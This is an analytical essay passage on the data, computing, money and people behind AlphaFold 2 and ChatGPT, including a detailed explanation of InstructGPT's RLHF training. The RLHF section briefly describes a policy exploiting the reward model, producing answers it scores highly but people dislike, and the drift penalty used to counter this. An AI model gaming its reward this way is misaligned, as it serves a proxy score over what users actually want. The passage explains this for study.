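| IPA and recycling together | 12 to 15 | Machine Learning Street Talk |
| BFD database | 0.4 | Jumper and colleagues |
| MGnify database | 0.7 | Jumper and colleagues |
| Both databases | 6.1 | Jumper and colleagues |

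The IPA result surprised many people. Equivariance was a fashionable research topic in 2021, and some researchers took AlphaFold 2 as proof that it was the key. In the talk transcribed by InfoCaptor, Jumper said this confused him, because removing IPA removes all the equivariance in the system and "it hurts a bit but only a bit". *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, an essay on the design, treats that ablation as one of the most revealing findings in the AlphaFold 2 publication. If the structure module works nearly as well without its most elaborate part, the Evoformer must have solved most of the problem before that module starts. Jumper agrees, and attributes more than 90% of both the computing and the accuracy to the Evoformer.

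Jumper concludes from results like these that many medium-sized ideas, and no single one, made the difference. The ablations are good evidence that no single idea was responsible, since even the most damaging one removed only about half of AlphaFold 2's gain over AlphaFold 1. The simplest candidate for a single big idea is replacing the older type of network with a plain Transformer, which Jumper says leaves the accuracy about the same.

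The ablations support the positive half of Jumper's claim less well. His image of a baseball team winning on doubles suggests gains that add up, and these don't. Removing BFD and MGnify one at a time lowers the score by 1.1 points in total, but removing them together lowers it by 6.1, because each can supply related sequences when the other is missing. IPA and recycling seem to cover for each other in the same way. Jumper said the team solved most problems two ways because that was better than solving them once. So a small loss from one ablation can mean that the part hardly matters, or that it matters a lot and has a substitute.

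Some ideas also mattered more than others. Jumper thinks that attaching a frame of reference to each residue, which made FAPE possible, was more important than IPA, and he called FAPE "one of the breakthroughs early on". If the Evoformer is responsible for nine tenths of the accuracy, AlphaFold 2 had either one big idea or several medium ones, depending partly on how one counts the Evoformer. Counting it as several seems fairer, because it combines two-way exchange between the tables, triangle updates and repetition, and the team could have dropped any of these and kept the others.

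Researchers outside DeepMind have since studied which parts of AlphaFold 2 matter most. In *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, Hayes and Krishnan (2025) switched off components of a trained network and measured how much its predictions for 154 proteins worsened, using the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. Skipping the attention down the columns of the MSA did more harm than skipping any other kind of attention. Skipping every kind except column attention lowered the score by just 0.089 on the median protein. Skipping triangle attention made little difference for most proteins, while the effect of skipping the multiplicative triangle update varied widely from one protein to the next.

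The largest losses in that study, 0.77 and 0.83, came from skipping the plain processing layers found in every Transformer. Hayes and Krishnan did not retrain the network after removing each part, so the remaining parts were still tuned to work with the missing one. Their results are therefore better evidence of what the finished network uses than of what the design needs, for which DeepMind's retrained versions are better evidence. Both sets of results suggest that the triangle updates can partly replace each other.

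DeepMind acted on its own ablations when it designed AlphaFold 3, released in 2024. The intermediate structures had suggested that most of AlphaFold 2's work after the first few blocks was geometric, so the team cut the Evoformer down to a few blocks and followed it with a simpler design that mostly ignores the MSA, and accuracy improved. *SimpleFold* (2025) goes further and uses a general-purpose design without the specialised parts. To check that the model wasn't just relying on what AlphaFold 2 had learned, its developers trained a version without AlphaFold 2 predictions. It still reached reasonable accuracy, though including the predictions made it more accurate. Some of the ideas that made AlphaFold 2 work in 2020 were therefore one of several ways to reach the goal, though the team was the first to find any.

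### Training the same design on 1% of the structures

Ablations compare ideas with each other, but comparing the ideas with the data required training AlphaFold 2's design on less data. DeepMind had published the code for making predictions but not the code for training. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) wrote their own training code and rebuilt the training data for *OpenFold*, a project from Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University and several partners.

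The OpenFold group first checked that their copy performed like the original. Trained from scratch on all the data, OpenFold scored a mean lDDT of 0.911 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on nearly 200 newly solved proteins, against 0.913 for AlphaFold 2. *OpenProteinSet* (2023), which describes the rebuilt data, also compares the two on 90 domains from the 2022 round of CASP. OpenFold averaged 73.8 GDT and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, and OpenFold did at least as well on half of the domains. The group did have some help from the original, because they used AlphaFold 2 to predict the structures in their self-distillation set.

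For the main experiment, they drew random samples of 1,000 to 17,000 chains from the roughly 132,000 protein chains in the training set and trained a new network on each sample. They left out self-distillation, because predictions from a fully trained network would have passed on information from the rest of the PDB. The network reaches about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of its training time, so they stopped each run early, which made so many runs practical.

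The network trained on 10,000 chains passed 0.81 after 7,000 training steps, while the one trained on the full set peaked at 0.83 after 20,000. The network trained on 1,000 chains, 0.76% of the data, reached 0.64. AlphaFold 1 had trained on more than 100,000 chains, and its median score at CASP13 was 0.62. Ahdritz and colleagues concluded that AlphaFold 2's design was 100 times more data-efficient than AlphaFold 1's. Jumper cites this result in his talks to argue that research helped as much as a hundredfold increase in data would have.

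The group also tested whether variety mattered more than quantity. They sorted proteins by overall fold and removed whole categories from the training data. A network trained on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the fold types did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains picked at random. With 5% of the fold types, about 2,000 chains, the score on the standard test proteins dropped to 0.57. But a network trained almost entirely on proteins made of helices, which are coiled stretches, still scored 0.69, and one trained mostly on proteins made of flat sheets scored 0.71. The researchers inferred that the design learns mainly from local patterns, which recur in proteins of very different overall shape.

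### How far ideas can replace data

The hundredfold figure is rough, because AlphaFold 1's 0.62 comes from the CASP13 proteins and OpenFold's 0.64 from a different set, which may have been easier. The gap between the two scores is small enough for that to matter. Even so, AlphaFold 2's design had about a hundredth of the training structures, so it would have to do much worse on the CASP13 proteins to overturn the basic finding.

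The experiment also reduced only the number of known structures used for training, not the sequence data. As Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge, the network trained on 1,000 chains still received full alignments, drawn from databases of billions of sequences, for every protein it learned from or predicted. The network learns to get from an alignment to a structure, and alignments already contain much of the answer. Before neural networks, researchers could work out some structures from the positions that change together, without training on any known structures. The ideas therefore replaced some of crystallographers' work, but not the work of sequencing proteins and collecting the sequences.

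A network that scores 0.64 performs about as well as AlphaFold 1, which was little use to biologists, while the full system scores 0.91. Some of the difference comes from longer training and self-distillation, so the experiment doesn't show how much comes from the extra structures. The short runs also failed to learn the rarer local shapes.

Proteins that switch between two different folds show the dependence on known structures more directly. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reviews a test in which researchers generated about 300,000 predictions for 92 such proteins whose alternative folds were in AlphaFold 2's training data. AlphaFold 2 found the alternative fold in 35% of cases. It did so for only one of seven proteins whose alternative folds were not in the training data. The researchers concluded that the successes came from matching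 an alignment to structures memorised in training. Seven proteins is a small sample, and fold-switchers are unusual. But other researchers retrained AlphaFold 2 without the alternative structures, and their results fit the same pattern. The retrained version predicted 57% of those structures, mostly where the change was small or moderate, and systematically missed the large changes.

The design also depended on the full PDB, because the team chose among its ideas by scoring networks trained on all the structures. A group with only 1,000 structures in 2018 could in principle have built AlphaFold 2 and beaten AlphaFold 1, but it would have had far less evidence about which ideas to keep, so the experiment shows only how much the ideas help once they have been found.

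## AlphaFold 2: the data, computers and money behind it

Other people had already supplied most of what the DeepMind team needed to search for good ideas. The slides for the team's talk at the CASP14 conference, *AlphaFold 2* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2020), list the databases the system used and state that all of the data were public. Alphabet paid for the salaries and computers, and a group of academics with a US government grant ran the test that made the result credible.

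### The Protein Data Bank

Structural biologists set up the Protein Data Bank (PDB) in 1971, and depositing structures in it was voluntary at first. *Protein Data Bank (PDB)* (Berman and Burley, 2025) describes how that changed. In the 1980s Fred Richards and his colleagues drew up a petition demanding that scientists deposit a structure before they could publish it. The International Union of Crystallography issued guidelines in 1989, and in time most journals and many funders made deposition a condition. Without these requirements, DeepMind would have had only the structures that experimenters chose to share.

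The Protein Data Bank reached 10,000 structures by 1999, 100,000 by 2014 and about 170,000 by the time of CASP14. At least 60,000 structural biologists have contributed to it, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)*. The archive's staff check each structure and put it into a standard format, which makes the collection much easier to train a network on. Berman and Burley calculate that this work cost about $420 per new structure in 2023, less than 1% of the cost of determining even an inexpensive structure.

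Estimates of the cost of replacing the archive come to about $20 billion. Kahn quotes an estimate by University of Toronto researchers that determining one structure by X-ray crystallography takes about 12 months and $120,000, which comes to $20.4 billion for 170,000 structures. The archive's managers get similar totals. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, a web page from the American branch, puts the replacement cost above $20 billion, and *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, an article on the European branch, gives about $19 billion. The American figure is also a cost per structure, assumed to be $100,000, multiplied by more than 200,000 structures, so its agreement with the first total adds little confidence.

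The price per structure is the weakest part of the calculation. Pacific Standard's *Protein Data Bank Deposits Are Life's Building Blocks* put the average cost between $50,000 and $250,000, and that of a complicated structure at $1 million to $2 million. Using the range for the average, the $20 billion total could be anywhere from $8.5 billion to $42.5 billion. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* (2014) used a price of about $70,000 for laboratories that determine structures in bulk, and estimated that redoing the nearly 90,000 structures of the time might cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

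The number of structures is also too high, because the team trained only on those released by the end of April 2018. If the archive grew by about 12,000 a year after that, it held roughly 140,000 structures on that date, which would cost $17 billion to replace. Many entries are also near-copies, such as the same protein with a different drug attached. Jumper and colleagues put the number of unique proteins with known structures at around 100,000, and they gave less weight to proteins with many close relatives in the archive when picking training examples.

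A deliberately low estimate of the cost of determining the archive's protein structures, 100,000 proteins at $50,000 each, is $5 billion, more than seven times DeepMind's 2019 loss. Experimenters determined the structures for their own reasons, and DeepMind could download them free of charge. The sum doesn't measure the archive's value to DeepMind, since a network trained on 1% of the structures could match AlphaFold 1.

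### Billions of sequences

AlphaFold 2 also needed related sequences for every protein it learned from or predicted. The idea that positions in contact change together came from academic research. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, traces it to a 1994 paper by Göbel and colleagues.

The idea became much more useful as sequencing got cheaper. Researchers need many related sequences to see that two positions change together, and in 1994 few were available for most proteins. Rothman writes that methods based on these correlations took over in the early 2000s, when the number of known sequences was growing far faster than the number of known structures. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), an essay by Mohammed AlQuraishi, the Columbia researcher whose group later built OpenFold, credits a 2016 paper by Jinbo Xu with deep learning's first real impact on structure prediction.

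By 2020 UniProt, the standard public database of protein sequences, held about 180 million of them. The AlphaFold team also used the Big Fantastic Database (BFD), which it built with Martin Steinegger and which covers 2.2 billion sequences, many of them from soil and seawater. Biologists can sequence all the DNA in a soil sample without growing or identifying the microbes in it, so such samples yield proteins that no one has studied.

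To build BFD, Jumper and colleagues collected 2.4 billion protein sequences and grouped those that were at least 30% identical, which gave 345 million groups. They dropped groups with fewer than three members, which give little evidence of which positions change together, leaving 61 million. They then matched 166 million sequences from another collection to these groups and sorted the roughly 25 million that fitted none into new ones. This produced 66 million families, and the team aligned the sequences within each. A search of BFD compares a new protein with these 66 million alignments, so one match brings in a whole family of relatives.

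The team released BFD publicly, and several other groups used it at CASP14. DeepMind also used other people's software for much of the work outside the neural network. It searched the databases with jackhmmer and HHblits and tidied up the final structures with OpenMM, a physics program.

AlphaFold 2's accuracy depended on its very large sequence collections. In ablation tests, removing BFD lowered the average score by 0.4 GDT and removing MGnify, another collection of sequences from environmental samples, lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1.

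In all three tests, accuracy barely changed for most proteins but changed by more than 20 points for a few. An average loss of 6 points could arise if one protein in ten lost 50 points and the rest lost about one each. This pattern fits the finding that accuracy drops sharply once an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences. If a protein has hundreds of relatives in the ordinary databases, AlphaFold 2 doesn't need BFD or MGnify. If it has five relatives there and 40 in each of the big collections, AlphaFold 2 can do without one of them but not both.

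The test measured only the value of the extra collections, because the team left the ordinary databases in place. Removing all the sequence data would have reduced accuracy far more. The team also didn't retrain the networks, which might have learned to predict better from alignments with fewer sequences.

ORF8, a small coronavirus protein in CASP14, shows how much a few sequences can matter. The team searched another public database and added five sequences to the protein's alignment by hand. It also tried extra versions of the network until one gave a confident prediction. That prediction scored 87 GDT, but the team listed the manual work on ORF8 among the things that had gone badly.

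### The final run and the runs before it

The team trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of the third version of the TPU, Google's own chip for training neural networks. Each core is a processor that can work on its own share of the training examples. DeepMind described this equipment as about 16 TPUs, roughly equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most other laboratories use.

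Training ran on 128 cores. The main stage took about a week, and fine-tuning on longer stretches of protein took about four more days, for a total of about 34,000 core-hours. At an assumed price of a dollar per core-hour, the run would cost about $34,000, less than a third of the estimated cost of one crystal structure. DeepMind called the amount of computing relatively modest by the standards of large machine-learning models in 2020.

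The team trained five versions of the final network, plus an earlier one to predict structures for the extra training examples. If each had needed the full eleven days, all six together would have used about 8,400 core-days. Predicting the 355,993 extra structures would have added around 250 days on a single GPU, at about a minute per protein, the speed Jumper and colleagues reported for their later, faster code. A well-equipped university could still have done all of this computing.

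The search for the design probably used far more computing than the final training run. In the talk transcribed by InfoCaptor, Jumper said that "the real cost of compute is the cost of ideas that didn't work". He gave no total, but a rough calculation suggests he is right. Suppose that 20 researchers each tried one idea a week from the CASP13 results in December 2018 until CASP14 opened in May 2020, or about 1,500 trials. Since the network gets most of its accuracy very early in training, a trial might need as little as 3% of a full run, or 42 core-days. Together the trials would use about 63,000 core-days, 45 times as much as the final run.

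Many of the real trials must have taken longer than that. Jumper said the team improved its system about 1% at a time, and a gain of 1% in a short run can't be reliably told apart from chance, since two networks trained the same way come out slightly different. The team averaged three complete runs to get a baseline for its published ablations. On the other hand, 20 people may not have produced an idea worth testing every week. The total could easily be several times higher or lower than 63,000, but it is hard to find assumptions that bring it below what the final run used.

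So a university group that knew the finished design could have trained AlphaFold 2, as the OpenFold group later did. To find the design itself, the group would have needed enough computing to try hundreds of ideas and discard most of them, which is mainly where DeepMind had the advantage.

### Who paid for the search

DeepMind had no products of its own to sell while it was building AlphaFold. The accounts it filed with the British company register show how it paid its staff. BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind takes on billion-dollar debt and loses $572 million* covered the 2018 filing. Bloomberg's *Google's DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) and The Standard covered the 2019 filing. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google's business* (2021) and ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* reported the 2020 figures.

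| Year | Revenue | Staff costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | £102.8 million | £398 million | £470.2 million loss |
| 2019 | £265.5 million | £468 million | £476.6 million loss |
| 2020 | £826.2 million | about £473 million | £43.8 million profit |

ITPro gave £473 million as DeepMind's staff costs for 2019, but the figure fits 2020 better, because Analytics India Magazine reported that staff costs rose modestly that year from £467 million.

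Alphabet covered DeepMind's losses. At the end of 2018 DeepMind owed its owner £883 million. In 2019 Google's Irish subsidiary waived a £1.1 billion loan and the interest on it, an amount equal to most of the £1.25 billion that DeepMind lost from 2017 to 2019. In both 2018 and 2019, DeepMind's parent also promised to support it for at least another year. DeepMind could therefore formally count on only about a year of funding at a time, but Alphabet kept renewing it throughout the project, which lasted more than four years.

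DeepMind's 2020 profit came from payments by the rest of Alphabet, which were still its only revenue. That revenue more than tripled in a year when DeepMind announced no sales outside the group, and ITPro mentioned a suggestion of creative accounting. DeepMind did do some work for Google, including on Google Maps and on battery life in Android phones, but Alphabet set the price internally. The profit therefore depended on how much Alphabet decided to pay, and is little guide to what DeepMind's research would have earned on the open market.

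Only a small part of this money went to AlphaFold. In 2019 DeepMind's staff costs averaged about £470,000 per employee. Using the earlier, generous estimate that the core team put in 28 person-years between the two contests, its staff costs come to about £13 million, or 1% of what DeepMind spent on staff from 2018 to 2020. The team may well have cost more than the average, since leading AI researchers could earn over $1 million a year, but doubling the estimate still gives only £26 million. Neither figure includes the computers, the colleagues who helped or the years before the restart.

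AlphaFold accounts for only part of DeepMind's loss, because most of the company was working on other things. But an outsider would have needed more than £13 million to do the same. It would have had to hire the team, rent the computers and bet everything on one project, whereas DeepMind already employed the people and could survive a failure. Hassabis joked to Kahn that the company had ex-physicists and ex-biologists "just lying around", but such a staff would be expensive for anyone else to assemble.

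### A test run by other people

The team had its own test set, so it could have developed AlphaFold 2 without CASP. But it had tuned the system to that set, so it would have had a harder time convincing anyone else that the system worked.

CASP's blind test depends on experimenters agreeing to keep their new structures private until the contest is over. CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020) describes teams from more than 20 countries and lists the US National Institutes of Health as one of the funders. DeepMind got a rigorous outside test without organising or paying for it.

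AlphaFold 2 gave the best prediction for 88 of the 97 targets, and AlQuraishi's essay explains why the test was difficult. The organisers look for proteins that differ from known structures, which makes the targets harder than a typical new entry in the PDB. AlQuraishi had worried that 2020 might have been an easy year, but the organisers measured the difficulty and found the targets harder than in the previous few rounds.

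Specialists could also tell from earlier contests how unusual a median score of 92.4 was, because the best team's scores had hardly changed for about a decade before AlphaFold 1. AlQuraishi had not expected scores above 90 on most targets until the late 2020s. When he heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed that its median would be around 80.

CASP tests a team together with its program, and the AlphaFold team stepped in by hand on a few targets besides ORF8. These were too few to account for its lead on 88 targets. The longest protein, an RNA polymerase with 2,180 amino acids, was too big for the system at the time, so the researchers predicted it in four parts and used these as templates for the whole chain. They later trained the system to handle such chains without help.

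DeepMind deliberately chose a problem with these advantages. Hassabis's criteria for choosing problems, which he described in his Nobel lecture, include an enormous number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Protein structure already met all of these criteria when DeepMind took it up in 2016.

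## ChatGPT: the models, methods and money behind it

Conversation fits Hassabis's criteria less well than protein structure does. OpenAI had plenty of text to train on, but nobody had a score like GDT for the quality of an answer. The company first pretrained a large general model to predict the next piece of text, a task a computer can score automatically. It then paid people to compare the model's answers and trained a second model to imitate their judgements, which gave it a way to score answers. OpenAI had done most of this work before a group there turned the result into a chat program in 2022.

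### From the Transformer to GPT-3

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a design for tasks such as machine translation. Most of the leading translation networks then read a sentence word by word, so each step could not start until the one before had finished. The Transformer uses attention to relate all the words at once, and engineers can spread that work over many chips. It translated English into German better than any earlier system and took much less time to train. Six of the eight authors listed Google addresses. Google let them publish the design, so OpenAI could use it for free. One of them, Łukasz Kaiser, was working at OpenAI by 2021.

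GPT is OpenAI's series of Transformers. The first model, from 2018, had about 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion a year later, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. GPT-3's developers kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged but made the model bigger and trained it on more text.

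The extra size gave GPT-3 abilities that nobody had trained into it directly. When users gave it a few worked examples of a task before a new case, it often continued the pattern correctly. In a test of supplying the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 86% right when it had examples to follow, while the best earlier system had scored 68%. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion among researchers, the participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a bigger model and more text.

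OpenAI had some evidence beforehand that this would work. Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and Sam McCandlish of OpenAI had predicted that language models would keep improving as they grew. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Errors in predicting text fell along a smooth curve as computing increased, so researchers could use small models to predict fairly well how a big one would perform. The AlphaFold team had no such curve and had to test each new idea.

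### What GPT-3 cost

Brown and colleagues estimated the computing for a training run with a simple formula. A model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process one token, which is a word or part of a word, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³

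Researchers usually express the compute used to train the largest version of GPT-3 as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day. GPT-2 had needed only tens of these. The seven smaller versions of GPT-3 needed about 515 between them, or 14% of the largest version's total, so researchers could test the forecast with relatively little compute.

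Brown and colleagues gave no price, but a rough estimate is possible. If each GPU performed 30 trillion useful operations a second and cost $1.50 an hour to rent, the run would have taken 2.9 million GPU-hours and cost about $4.4 million. That is some 130 times the $34,000 estimated earlier for AlphaFold 2's final run. Either assumption could be off by a factor of two, but the gap would still be very large.

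At that price, the developers could not afford to retrain the model to correct a mistake. They had tried to remove passages from the training text that also appeared in their planned tests, since a model trained on those passages would score too well. A bug in the filter let some through, and they found it only after training. They measured the effect on scores, which was mostly negligible, and left out the tests with the most overlap. DeepMind, by contrast, could afford to train AlphaFold 2's network repeatedly.

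The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors. OpenAI had about 150 staff a few months later, so roughly one in five worked on it, compared with about one in thirty at DeepMind for AlphaFold 2. According to the paper, four people ran the pretraining experiments, and seven wrote the software for training models too large for a single chip. Six others made OpenAI's computers run it efficiently, and several more studied bias and possible misuse. One participant in the 2021 discussion likened projects of this size to particle accelerator experiments, which need many people with different skills.

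The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, but more people contributed to the work. Brown and colleagues thanked OpenAI's entire infrastructure and supercomputing teams without naming the members. Altman later wrote in a blog post that OpenAI would not be OpenAI without Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who built much of the infrastructure behind its discoveries. Neither is an author of the paper, but Brown and colleagues thanked them for suggesting tasks.

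### Microsoft's investment

Altman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that OpenAI's founders started with no product in mind and did not realize how expensive the computers would become. By 2019 the company had worked out how performance grew with scale, and it needed its new for-profit arm to pay for that scale.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, a little less than DeepMind lost in 2018 and 2019 together. In return, OpenAI agreed to rent cloud computing only from Microsoft and to develop new supercomputing technology with it (OpenAI, 2019). Bass (2019) noted in Bloomberg that the deal also gave Microsoft a prominent cloud customer. Some of the investment would therefore come back to Microsoft as payment for computing.

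Ten months later Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built with OpenAI for OpenAI's use. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft just built ‘one of the top five most powerful’ supercomputers* (2020), it was a single system with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 GPUs. Each GPU server had a network connection of 400 gigabits per second. GPT-3 was too big for one GPU, so the engineers had to split it across many, which needed fast connections to exchange partial results throughout training. Data Center Dynamics reported Microsoft's claim that the machine would have ranked fifth among the world's supercomputers.

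Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on part of a Microsoft cluster, probably this machine or an early section of it. At the speed assumed above, all 10,000 GPUs would have finished the run in about 12 days. A university could have afforded AlphaFold 2's final run, but hardly any universities could have found 10,000 connected GPUs in 2020.

### Code and GPT-3.5

GPT-3 was hard to sell. OpenAI offered it to other companies through an API, a service that lets their software send text to the model and receive a continuation. Altman told Stratechery that customers built a real business with it in only one area, writing advertising copy. OpenAI then improved the model by adding computer code to its training data and teaching it to follow instructions.

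*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a set of GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters trained further on Python files. The researchers collected the files from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and kept 159 gigabytes after filtering. To test Codex, they wrote 164 programming problems by hand, because the web already held solutions to most existing ones, and ran each generated program to check it. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts at each problem, Codex solved 70.2%.

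OpenAI's next general model, GPT-3.5, belonged to a series trained on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021, according to OpenAI's index of its models, as quoted in *GPT-3.5*. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that GPT-3.5 finished training at the beginning of 2022 and turned out to be quite good at both language and code. OpenAI published no paper on GPT-3.5, so nobody outside the company can say how many people built it or how much computing it used. The best available evidence about the model that ChatGPT ran on is the record of its predecessors.

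### How people's preferences become a score

A pretrained model tends to continue a request instead of answering it. For example, when a user asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories.

The remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is older than GPT-3. Paul Christiano and colleagues used it in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. They estimated that 5,000 human judgements took about five hours and would cost around $36 at the US minimum wage. One of the six authors was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, so the laboratory that built AlphaFold also contributed to the method behind ChatGPT. An OpenAI team then applied RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human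 feedback* (2020), in which people compared two summaries at a time and chose the better one.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method to almost any request a user might type, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Their method has three steps, with most of the human work in the first two.

**Written demonstrations.** OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, here called raters, to write good answers to sample requests, or prompts. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these examples, using the same next-word training as before. The raters had to write most of the early prompts themselves, because GPT-3's customers rarely typed plain instructions. In early 2021 OpenAI gave customers a first version of the improved model, with a notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed. From then on,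 customers supplied most of the new prompts.

**Ranked answers and a reward model.** The researchers next had their models write between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a rater ranked the answers from best to worst. Ranking is efficient because one ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and one of nine gives 36. The researchers used the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The training adjusts the reward model to lower this loss:

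loss = −(1 / C) × E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the rater preferred, y⁻ is the other answer and r is the reward model's score. E means the average over the comparisons. C is the number of pairs in a ranking, and dividing by it stops a ranking of nine answers from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference in scores into a probability.

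If the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.5 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1. σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater would choose the first answer, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training would have adjusted the two scores more strongly towards the rater's choice. Only the difference between scores affects the loss, so the researchers shifted all the scores to make the raters' own demonstrations average zero.

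**Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting.** In the last step, the fine-tuned model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training program adjusts the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This needs no further human work, so the researchers could use another 31,000 unlabelled customer prompts. The adjustment method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), came from a 2017 paper by Schulman and others.

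The danger is that the model finds answers the reward model scores highly and people would dislike. The reward model has seen only ordinary answers, so its scores for very strange ones mean little. Ouyang and colleagues therefore made the model pay for moving away from its starting point. It maximises this quantity:

objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives it. If the two are equal, the logarithm is zero and the model pays nothing. Suppose instead that an answer has 100 tokens and the model has made each of them 20% more likely than before. The whole answer is then about 80 million times as likely. The logarithm of that is 18.2, and the researchers set β to 0.02, so the model pays a penalty of about 0.36. Changing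 that much is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than 0.36.

The last term counters a side effect of reinforcement learning, which made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers mixed in ordinary next-word training on passages z from the original training text, and γ sets the weight of this training. The added training recovered most of the lost ability, and raters liked the answers about as much as before.

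### The small model that raters preferred

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of the training. Raters comparing answers to the same prompt preferred those from a version with only 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the full-size model received the same training, raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

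GPT-3 did better when its prompt began with a helpful introduction and some examples. To make the comparison fair, two of the researchers competed for an hour to find the best introduction. Raters still preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 with this help 71% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, such as summarising an article, InstructGPT invented details 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

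The raters who judged the models had also helped train them, so they might have preferred InstructGPT because it matched their own taste. But raters who had produced no training data preferred it about as strongly. Even so, people's preference for a model's answers doesn't show that the model knows more. More than half of the prompts asked for writing or ideas, and people tend to prefer an answer that does what they asked. On a test of truthfulness, the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. InstructGPT also accepted false premises, and offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

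Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the full-size model together used about 65 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of what GPT-3's pretraining had used. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that this kind of training helped their customers more than making a model 100 times larger, with much less computing. Similarly, the OpenFold result showed that AlphaFold 2's better design could match AlphaFold 1 with about 1% of the structures.

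The method reduced the computing needed but not the amount of training text. OpenAI trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same 300 billion tokens as the largest GPT-3 and used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to fine-tune it. It built ChatGPT by applying the method to GPT-3.5, not to a small model, so users got a model that had learned a great deal and also answered the question they had asked.

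More examples of the wrong kind would not have helped either. Other researchers had built large public collections of language tasks with instructions. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the full-size GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a different collection, and raters preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. Public collections consist largely of tasks that a computer can mark, such as classifying a sentence, and few customers wanted help with such tasks.

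### The people outside the laboratory

| Contribution | Number of people | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 8 authors | Vaswani and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | 31 authors | Brown and colleagues |
| Codex | 58 authors | Chen and colleagues |
| InstructGPT | 20 authors | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Demonstrations and rankings | About 40 raters | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | About 5,200 customers | Calculated from Ouyang and colleagues |
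| Training text for GPT-3 | Millions of writers | Brown and colleagues |

The three OpenAI papers list 89 different authors, compared with 42 on the two AlphaFold papers. The GPT-3 and Codex papers share 13 authors, but only three of the 20 InstructGPT authors are also on the GPT-3 paper, and nobody is on all three. This fits Morikawa's description of separate research teams for pretraining and fine-tuning. Each project had a modest-sized team, but the chat group built on the work of all of them.

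It is hard to say whether a count of the people involved should include the raters. OpenAI found them through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies labelled data. The researchers chose people who agreed with them about which texts were offensive and which answers were best, and who responded well to sensitive requests. Among the 19 raters who answered an anonymous survey, the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. About the same share said the pay was fair, though unhappy raters may not have replied.

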